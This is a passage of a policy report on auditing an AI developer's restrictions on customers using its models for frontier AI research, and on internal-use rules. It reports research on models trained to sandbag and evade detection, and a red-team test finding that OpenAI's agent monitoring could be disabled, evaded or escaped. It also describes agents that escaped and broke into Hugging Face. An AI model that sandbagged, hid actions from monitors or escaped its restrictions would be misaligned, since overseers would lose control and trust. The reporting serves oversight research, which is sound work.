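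Repeated monitoring adds false alarms. An auditor who ran such a test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold reduces the problem but requires more attempts. Cost has already ended one project of this kind, in which a programmer tested five models four times a day for 40 days at $5 a day, according to the probability-tracking study by Chauvin and his co-authors.

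The hardest requirement to meet is a comparison group that uses Fable 5 without the safeguard, a version the public has never had. A tester could describe the same engineering task first as work on a language model and then as work on a weather model. A large gap in success would be suspicious, but the two tasks might not be equally hard. Partners with trusted access to Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but none of its classifiers, could make a fair comparison, but Anthropic would have to allow it and could limit what they published.

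### What deeper access would add

A deliberately weakened model could still be hard to recognise even with better access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that used only the models' answers failed because the weakened models convincingly imitated a less capable model. Examining the models' internal signals worked somewhat better, but the first team could also defeat simple versions of this method.

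Further training did bring out the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the weakened models' full performance. An outside auditor could not do this with Fable 5 unless Anthropic let them train a copy. Training can also improve a model that nobody has weakened, so a higher score afterwards does not by itself prove that a model was weakened.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how far they could see inside a model. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a deeper view in estimating whether a model treated two groups of people differently, but the deeper view was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported the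 model's real response or substituted one from a different input.

The first result suggests that an auditor could check whether Anthropic's safeguard treats customers alike, mainly by sending many requests from different accounts. The second suggests that a developer's description of a hidden measure would be hard to verify from the model's answers alone. But both results come from small classifiers that the researchers built themselves, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a frontier model.

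*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, points out that a developer can apply a measure only to certain requests, or even to one person, and quickly remove it, so even an auditor who examined the model's weights in March would learn nothing about an add-on that the company used in April. Forethought therefore proposes that companies pledge not to alter answers in undisclosed ways and publish a specification of the whole system as well as of the model. It expects outside verification to follow later.

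The most useful internal record for an auditor would probably be a dated log of every classifier, inserted instruction and add-on, showing which requests each one affected. The log would reveal little about how the model works, so it should be easier to share than the weights. To check that the log was complete, the auditor could send unidentified test requests from ordinary accounts throughout the year, then ask the company for its records of those requests. If the API had refused a request and the log showed nothing, the auditor would know that the log was unreliable. If a hidden measure had weakened an answer and the log left it out, the auditor would have to go back to comparing success rates to detect it.

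## Who audits AI developers now, and what is published?

Outside auditors examined Anthropic and OpenAI several times in 2026, looking mainly at whether models might misbehave inside the companies and how much AI speeds up their research. None appears to have checked the limits on what customers may do with Fable 5. The company usually controls how much of the evidence an auditor can publish, so even a thorough audit may leave the public with little to check.

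### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review, and that it can change the policy at any time.

METR has reviewed parts of several Anthropic reports. Anthropic gives it an unredacted version and other non-public material, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic can then revise the report. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences.

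METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found the evidence inadequate and kept that verdict in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR also noted that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

METR's review of 20 October covered a different part of the August Risk Report, on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that existing methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left some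 examples out of the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of that monitoring.

These reviews do not test the limit on customers, but a reviewer has a reason to. Anthropic's Fable 5 system card lists the frontier-development safeguard as one reason Claude is unlikely to undermine research at another AI company. A reviewer judging that argument could ask how often the safeguard misses such research.

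### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, which shows how a model behaves but little about the systems around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators roughly the access an employee has, usually at a desk in the company's offices. Nuclear regulators already work this way. In the United States, they station at least two resident inspectors at each plant.

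METR has tried the arrangement twice. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's own agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. The visit was meant to last two days, but according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI agreed to extend it so that the researchers could fix problems in earlier drafts.

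Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended its redactions, said METR's November study of research speed was separate from Anthropic's commitment.

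Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay continuously, because a company's systems change quickly and separate visits leave gaps. A company that refuses access to something should give the assessors a specific reason. Assessors would report serious findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to a government. METR's public account of its Anthropic pilot describes no such procedure. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of METR finding it, but METR had no formal way to escalate the problem if Anthropic had declined.

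The proposed minimum programme covers the monitoring of a company's own agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether the company's models are aligned. All three concern internal use, so an assessor who followed only this programme would not examine the safeguard on customers. Under the proposal, assessments would later expand, for instance to the protection of model weights and any promises companies make to slow down.

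Some of the methods would carry over easily. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors inspect how a company configures its classifiers and read a sample of flagged activity to count the false positives. Doing this for the frontier-development classifier would show its precision, which no outsider can measure. Assessors could also read the written rules and the list of exempt customers. Their continuous presence would help most with hidden measures, which a company can quickly remove. The main new difficulty is that the flagged conversations belong to customers, who may not want a third party to read them. Anthropic would have to remove identifying details, but those details often distinguish a rival from a university.

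### The UK institute's lost access

Governments also test models before release. The UK's government-backed AI Security Institute had tested each new Anthropic model offered for outside evaluation until Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic declined to submit that model to the institute but gave access to similar American bodies. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

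On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy must either be newer than the official implied or allow sharing once the American tests are over. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the report and had received no reply when it published.

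Opus 5.5 was the first Opus model with the frontier-development safeguard, so the delay affects a tester that could have examined it. The institute's researchers devised the boundary-point method that defeated Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and they could try something similar against this safeguard. Now that Opus 5.5 is on sale, they can test it as ordinary customers, within the terms of service. Only approved partners may use Mythos 5.1, so the researchers cannot test it that way and have no unrestricted version to compare with Fable 5.1.

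### Audits that companies have promised or must accept

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The White House announced the deadline on 3 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

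Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so each company must hire its auditor a month before it knows the standards the auditor will presumably apply. The standards will largely determine whether the audits cover limits on AI research. The frontier-development classifier would be included if the standards cover every safeguard a company claims to operate, but if they cover only security and the handling of a company's own models, an auditor will have no reason to check which customers a classifier turns away. Either way, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces embarrassment but no penalty set by law.

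State and European rules go further. According to Charnock and colleagues, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. One requirement is that they publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside experts to do so. The audit would therefore cover a developer's limit on customers only if the developer had included it in the framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators to test their models. California's SB 53 focuses on disclosure. Among other duties, developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

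Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals in late November. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill, and Anthropic sent Congress its own draft, which leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes this draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Depending on its final wording, such a bill could replace the Illinois audit with a different one or eliminate it.

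### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

Companies invited most of the outside auditors who have seen their internal data, and agreed on the terms with them. The table compares three completed assessments with the arrangement that Charnock and colleagues recommend. The last of the three, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

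| Assessment | What the auditor could examine | What the company could keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| METR on research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, about 15 interviews | Any non-public information |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Material bearing on seven agreed questions | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description of scope and terms |
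| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Answers to a detailed questionnaire and other non-public information | Some supporting context, though METR did not need approval to publish |
| Embedded assessors, as proposed | Whatever senior staff doing similar work can see | Narrowly defined sensitive information only |

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV. But AI companies give it valuable access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. A company that disliked a review could also decline to invite METR back. These pressures do not seem to have softened METR's conclusions, since it has twice this year found Anthropic's published evidence inadequate. The choice of which reviews take place may be a bigger source of bias. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect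 good results.

Other industries have rules on conflicts of interest. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and audit firms must disclose in writing each year any relationship that might affect their independence. Charnock and colleagues favour similar measures for AI, but reject a blanket ban on people with past ties to AI companies because so few others have the expertise. They also cite minimum conditions set by the AI Evaluator Forum, under which evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on the result. An auditor hired under the White House Accord could meet those conditions, but the company would still choose and presumably pay it.

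Auditors' ties to AI developers are harder to disclose when some are confidential. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. The policy covers METR's funding and relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets.

The right to publish is the most disputed term. In September, Amodei proposed that companies should be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but should not be able to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. This is narrower than Anthropic's right in the November assessment to remove anything non-public. But "commercially sensitive" is a broad category, and McCandlish cited it as one reason for the November redactions, so Anthropic might have made many of the same redactions under Amodei's rule.

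Some arrangements would include an exit clause, which lets a company withdraw before publication. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public could then learn only that an unfavourable audit had happened. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies have no power to block findings. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the auditor stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions and the company explaining which recommendations it will follow.

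For the November assessment, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz, and then published a shorter version with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought the report was worthwhile despite them. He suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version, an idea he credits to Kelsey Piper.

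### A private audit and a public one

In a private audit, a few people see the evidence and vouch for the result, while a claim is publicly auditable only if anyone with the skills can check it. Anthropic's August Risk Report gave less detail in its public version than in its private one. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but then called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

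Nothing in the public sentence was false, and Anthropic had reasons to doubt the higher figure. But a reader who saw only the public version would have taken two as the upper limit, when Anthropic wasn't sure it was. METR could point this out because it had read both versions, but it could not give readers what they needed to settle the question. Infobae reports that METR accepts that its November report did not make the evidence transparent. According to NDTV, METR's staff also disagreed to some extent about how to read the data, and outsiders can't evaluate those disagreements without seeing the same data.

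McCandlish's case for secrecy goes beyond protecting Anthropic's profits. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that the redacted details would help other developers go faster. If so, publishing them would worsen the danger that METR was measuring. He said that Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off. His argument is plausible for training methods, but outsiders cannot test it, because only people who have read the redacted passages know whether they contain methods others could use or information that would embarrass Anthropic.

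Auditors also benefit from confidentiality. A company will show more to someone who cannot disclose it, and employees speak more freely when their words won't appear in the news. Anything an auditor writes down may end up in court. Charnock and colleagues mention the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies that fear this may avoid putting damaging facts in writing or deny auditors access.

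For a limit on customers, most of these reasons apply to only part of the evidence. Publishing the classifier's exact rules and threshold would help people evade it, and publishing real conversations would expose customers. But an auditor could publish the number of requests flagged, the share flagged correctly, the rule for exemptions and the dates of changes without helping anyone train a model or evade the safeguard. If a private audit released only this information, students and academics would have answers to most of their questions about the limit, though readers would still have to trust the auditor's sampling.

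### Promises that change without notice

An auditor who holds a company to its published promises needs to know when the promises have changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies identify the changes they make to their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the 43 public versions from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with any changelogs, marked-up copies or announcements the companies issued.

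Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how binding the commitment was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

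xAI had published no account for four of the pairs. In the other eight, companies made 392 material changes. They announced 140 and did not mention 118. For the remaining 134, they named the general kind of commitment but did not make clear what had happened to it, for instance by writing that procedural commitments had changed. Silent changes make up 30% of the total if only the unmentioned ones count (118 ÷ 392), and 64% if the vague ones count too (252 ÷ 392).

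Of the 306 changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 230 weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to a less prominent document. By the 64% standard, companies did not mention 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may simply be keener to describe what they have added, and does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

Two of the silent or vague changes concern AI research and audits. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research had given a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The company replaced that figure with a reference to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in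 OpenAI's changelog mentioned the difference.

A redline, a copy with every edit marked, solves most of the problem of tracking policy changes. Anthropic published one for five of the seven revisions to its policy. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries missed two. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes. Anthropic's account did not mention 27 of them at all. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework with a list of changes across four versions, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the list.

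The figures depend on some judgment. Zhu used Claude models with a written codebook for both the first pass of coding and the independent checks, and no second person coded the documents. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 64% figure is less reliable than the 30%. Counting by document section rather than by commitment lowers the figures to 49% and 20%. Eight revisions are too few to establish which kind of announcement works best.

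Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework. By the stricter count, the share of changes made silently has not fallen since then. It was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, though these numbers are too small to show the law's effect. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what changed, so Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction.

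Zhu's study leaves out system cards, but they can change in the same way. The 0.03% traffic estimate was removed from the Fable 5 card, and by Zhu's standard that change would probably count as only partly announced. An auditor who started with the current card would not know there had been an estimate to check.

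## Does limiting customers slow self-improvement if the developer keeps using the model?

Anthropic's safeguard applies to customers' requests, while the company's own researchers keep using its strongest models. Anthropic's research would therefore move as fast as before, even if an auditor confirmed that the safeguard does everything the company claims. Some customers are rival developers, so slowing them affects who is ahead and by how much. It slows the most advanced work only if one of those rivals would otherwise have done that work first.

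### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the company with the top-ranked model stops using it for frontier work and everyone else gets access. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out, Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", and no company could pull far ahead of the others. In his view, Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its best model for frontier research and promising to sabotage others who tried. Howard opposes any slowdown, so his proposal serves mainly as a test of whether a company that calls for one and owns the best model is sincere enough to restrict its own staff first.

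The frontier would probably keep advancing, though. Under the rule, the leader's researchers would still have their skills, chips and older models, so they could build something better than they have now. The followers would speed up, and one of them could eventually take the lead.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the policies differ. Suppose AI progress is measured in units, and the leading company starts at 6 and its nearest follower at 0. Without the leader's top model, each company gains 1 unit a month. With it, the leader gains 1.5 and the follower 1.4. The last column shows how long the leader could stop work after month 12 before the follower caught up.

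| Policy | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Lead | Months the leader could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on customers only | 24 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Howard's rule | 18 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| No limits | 24 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Limits on both | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The leader reaches 24 units whether or not its customers face limits, so limiting them only widens its lead, from 7.2 units to 12. Howard's rule cuts the leader's progress over the year from 18 units to 12, which slows the frontier by a third.

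Under Howard's rule the two companies are level at month 15, when both have 21 units (6 + 15 for the leader, 1.4 × 15 for the follower). The follower then moves ahead, and the rule must restrict it instead. If the lead kept alternating after that, each company would be restricted about half the time, and both would gain about 1.2 units a month. The frontier would move faster than the 1 unit a month it made before month 15, but more slowly than the 1.5 it makes with no rule.

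The handover would be the hardest moment to manage. A company that had just taken the lead would have to stop using its best model for research, and everyone would have to agree that it was ahead. Public rankings often differ on which model is best. They also leave out unreleased models, so a company could escape the rule by keeping its strongest model private. It could also train the model to do badly on the tests that determine the ranking.

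The result also depends on how much the follower gains from the leader's model. If the model raised the follower's pace only to 1.1 units a month, the follower would need five years to catch up under Howard's rule. If the follower gained more from the model than its maker did, reaching say 1.6 units a month, it would eventually take the lead if access were unrestricted, so limiting customers would eventually slow the frontier. The follower seems unlikely to gain more than the maker while the maker has stronger unreleased models and a better understanding of how to use them.

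### Why a developer might still limit only its customers

Followers may be less careful than the leader, which was part of Anthropic's reason for the June safeguard. Suppose models become dangerous at 18 units. With limits on customers only, the leader reaches that level in month 8 and the follower in month 18. Under Howard's rule, the leader reaches it in month 12 and the follower just before month 13. The rule delays the first dangerous model by four months but brings the second forward by about five. Someone who trusts the leader and fears the follower will prefer Anthropic's arrangement, while someone who expects trouble from whoever arrives first will prefer Howard's.

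Events in 2026 give some reason to worry about whichever company is ahead. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face was an unreleased research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. No limit on customers could have prevented that. In the example, limits on both companies would delay the leader until month 12 and the follower until month 18, so they look best on both dates, but they also require the most enforcement.

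A lead can also give a company time for safety work. With limits on customers only, the leader could stop for a year after month 12 before the follower caught up, compared with less than a month under Howard's rule. This is probably the best argument for the June safeguard, but it holds only if the company uses its lead for safety work. Anthropic's condition for slowing down is that its rivals verifiably do the same, which leaves open what it would do with a long lead. The example also leaves out the effect of competition on effort, since a company with a rival close behind may cut corners that it would not cut with a year's lead.

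The most practical objection to Howard's rule is that nobody outside a company can now check whether it is keeping such a promise. Customers notice when a classifier refuses their requests, but a developer that abstained would leave no such evidence. Its staff could use the top model for a task with an innocent name and put the result into the next training run without rivals being able to find out. But the same objection applies to limiting both customers and the developer, and it doesn't show that limiting customers slows anyone who is ahead. It mainly explains why a company would choose to limit customers, which it can do alone and without an inspector.

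### Monitoring a company's own agents

An inspector checking for abstention would need a record of what the company's models do for its own staff. OpenAI already keeps part of such a record, because it monitors its internal agents for signs of misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of that system from 21 July to 11 August, separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, set out to find how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

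METR's testers estimated that only 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from models at least as capable as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They found two settings that could turn monitoring off for new agents, and a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its recent actions out of the monitors' view. They also found that Codex agents could in principle escape their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do.

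OpenAI has since reported fixing every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the testers had not checked the fixes. They tested the system as it stood on 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page account, that the public got only a broad summary, and that the testers could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

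This kind of monitoring could not enforce Howard's rule as it stands. OpenAI's monitors look for things like data theft and attempts to get past safeguards, not ordinary training research, which the agents are supposed to be doing. Someone would have to decide which tasks count as frontier work, as Anthropic's classifier does for customers. That is easier inside a company, where an inspector looking at a stalled training job would know who started it, which project it belonged to and how many chips it used. Anthropic often lacks this information when the request comes from a customer.

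The unmonitored traffic is a bigger problem. Up to a quarter of the activity went unmonitored, even though OpenAI wanted the system to work. A company with something to hide could move the forbidden research there.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI has interrupted its own research, which suggests that limits on a developer are feasible. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the interruption to the Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI expects staff to pause an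 activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false.

OpenAI now also wants a written safety argument before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, borrows the idea from industries such as aviation, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to argue so rigorously about AI models, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not staff use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Much of the speed-up in research would come from staff use.

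OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further, describing one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before release to customers. OpenAI's monitoring now covers every internal deployment in which the model uses tools. Its legal commitments are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it complies with Californian and European rules, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models used internally.

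Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November, comes closest to what an abstention rule would need. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which agents use a model must have an approved safety case and its own identification number. When a job requests output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered a halt, output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. OpenAI could use the same system to deny a particular model to every job that counted as frontier development, and an inspector could check the log to see whether the rule had been followed.

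For now OpenAI uses these controls against dangerous behaviour. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident to test its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. They would not flag a model that doubled the pace of research without misbehaving. OpenAI also decides itself whether a safety case is good enough, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decision.

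### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a different way to slow self-improvement, in which a company could use AI in its research as much as it likes, provided its staff can show they understand the results. Anthropic reported that by August Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning the model did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. People can approve work they don't understand, and the audits would check for this.

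Auditors with long-term access to the company would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment. They would study the records first and notify the responsible staff only once the auditors were ready to meet, leaving the staff too little time to cram. The meeting would last about 90 minutes and resemble a thesis defence. Staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They would need to explain the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions in depth, and to know the main results well. They would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry knows. No single person would need to know everything, as long as someone in the room could answer on each important point.

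The work then passes, passes with conditions, or fails. If it fails, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the staff have filled the gap. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and must withdraw earlier ones. Staff may appeal to a review board, and a failure must not count against them individually, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't understand.

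Auditors would need to check only a sample to catch a widespread problem. If a share *f* of the company's work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With a quarter of the work below standard, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With a tenth, 22 audits give a 90% chance, and with a twentieth, 45 audits do. If the share were smaller still, auditors would have to choose work that already looked suspicious, for example because people had spent little time reading it.

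Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in the public code of 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier level on code with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on about 2.8 times as much code, comments per line would have fallen to about 35%. The drop may therefore reflect the same effort spread over more code rather than growing carelessness, though each line still gets less scrutiny. Public projects also differ from research inside a leading company, where outsiders can't make the same count.

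Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or 1,000 hours, and about 150 hours of the company's time. That is too little to slow a large laboratory. Any slowdown would come from researchers taking time to understand what their agents had produced, and from releases stopped by a failed audit. No company has tried the method yet, and the proposed trial would not require anyone to stop work. If every team passed, the auditors could not tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy.

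Secret projects could also avoid the audits. Bodkin and colleagues answer that frontier research needs so much computing that a company's own controls would reveal a secret project. This is persuasive for a rogue team, but much less so for a project the company's leadership has approved. Their plan leaves out access to public models, because they consider automated research inside the leading companies a much larger and more immediate threat. If they are right, limiting customers addresses the smaller part of the problem, except when the customer is itself a leading developer.

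### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day. In a copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the signers withheld their names. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers a day later and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Willison reported 1,324 signers soon afterwards.

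The signers included Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

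The letter did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, supported by a third party, rather than a pause now. Howard's rule would have one company slow down alone, but no company could do so credibly, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals and nobody could confirm that it had slowed.

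Signing put little burden on the companies because the letter contained no promise about their own research. But the signers identified the danger as AI systems designing their successors faster than anyone can understand or control. That work happens mainly inside the signers' own companies, so it is hard to argue that limiting customers is enough. Anthropic has not claimed that it is.

### Rules for internal use that an inspector could check

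The week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed several rules for American companies. One, in *How to pace the US frontier*, is close to Howard's idea but applies to every company at once. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. No one would need to decide which company was ahead, and no companies would have to change places at month 15. The public would generally get a model before its maker could use it for research. The rule would also slow fast progress most, because a nine-month-old model is further behind the best one when models are improving quickly. Inspectors would still have to judge which activity counted as AI research, and the group would like to exempt safety work only if companies could not abuse the exemption.

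The group's other main option avoids much of that judgment by controlling chips. For example, a company might have to use 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would check what the chips were doing. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would have to publish the results, which would give them to its competitors. To keep companies from improving their models through customers, the group would forbid training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside. This plan is nearly the opposite of a limit on customers, because serving customers keeps chips away from the company's own research.

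A cap on capability would stop the frontier from advancing. The essay *AI breakout time*, which uses the nuclear deal with Iran as its model, describes a cap that would let followers catch up with the leader but let nobody go further. In its worked example, the leader would stay at 6 units and a follower using the leader's model would catch up in a little over four months. Howard expected abstention alone to produce this result, but it requires an explicit cap on everyone.

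Another approach would let companies use their best models but require them to give rival developers access to the same ones. This is the "no limits" row in the worked example, so the calculated slowdown is zero. Any slowdown would have to come from weaker incentives, since a company gains less from building an excellent research model if its rivals can use it too. Rivals could partly check compliance by sending requests to the model. But a company could quietly give them a weakened version, as Anthropic did to some customers in June, and they would have trouble proving it without access to the original.

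The least demanding option is for companies to publish information about how far they have automated their research, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends. This information could show that a developer's internal use was growing while it restricted its customers, but it would not limit that use. *The scramble*, an essay on preparing for an agreement, lists as an open question how anyone would know when it was time to act on a promise to stop before recursive self-improvement.

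## Should the company that builds the model decide who may use it for AI research?

For now, the developer decides. Anthropic alone chose which AI research Fable 5 would refuse to help with, and it needed no outside approval for the change a day later. A developer has good reasons to want this freedom, because it understands its model better than anyone else and can act quickly. But it is a poor judge of whether its rivals can be trusted, since it profits when they fall behind.

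### The case for leaving it to the developer

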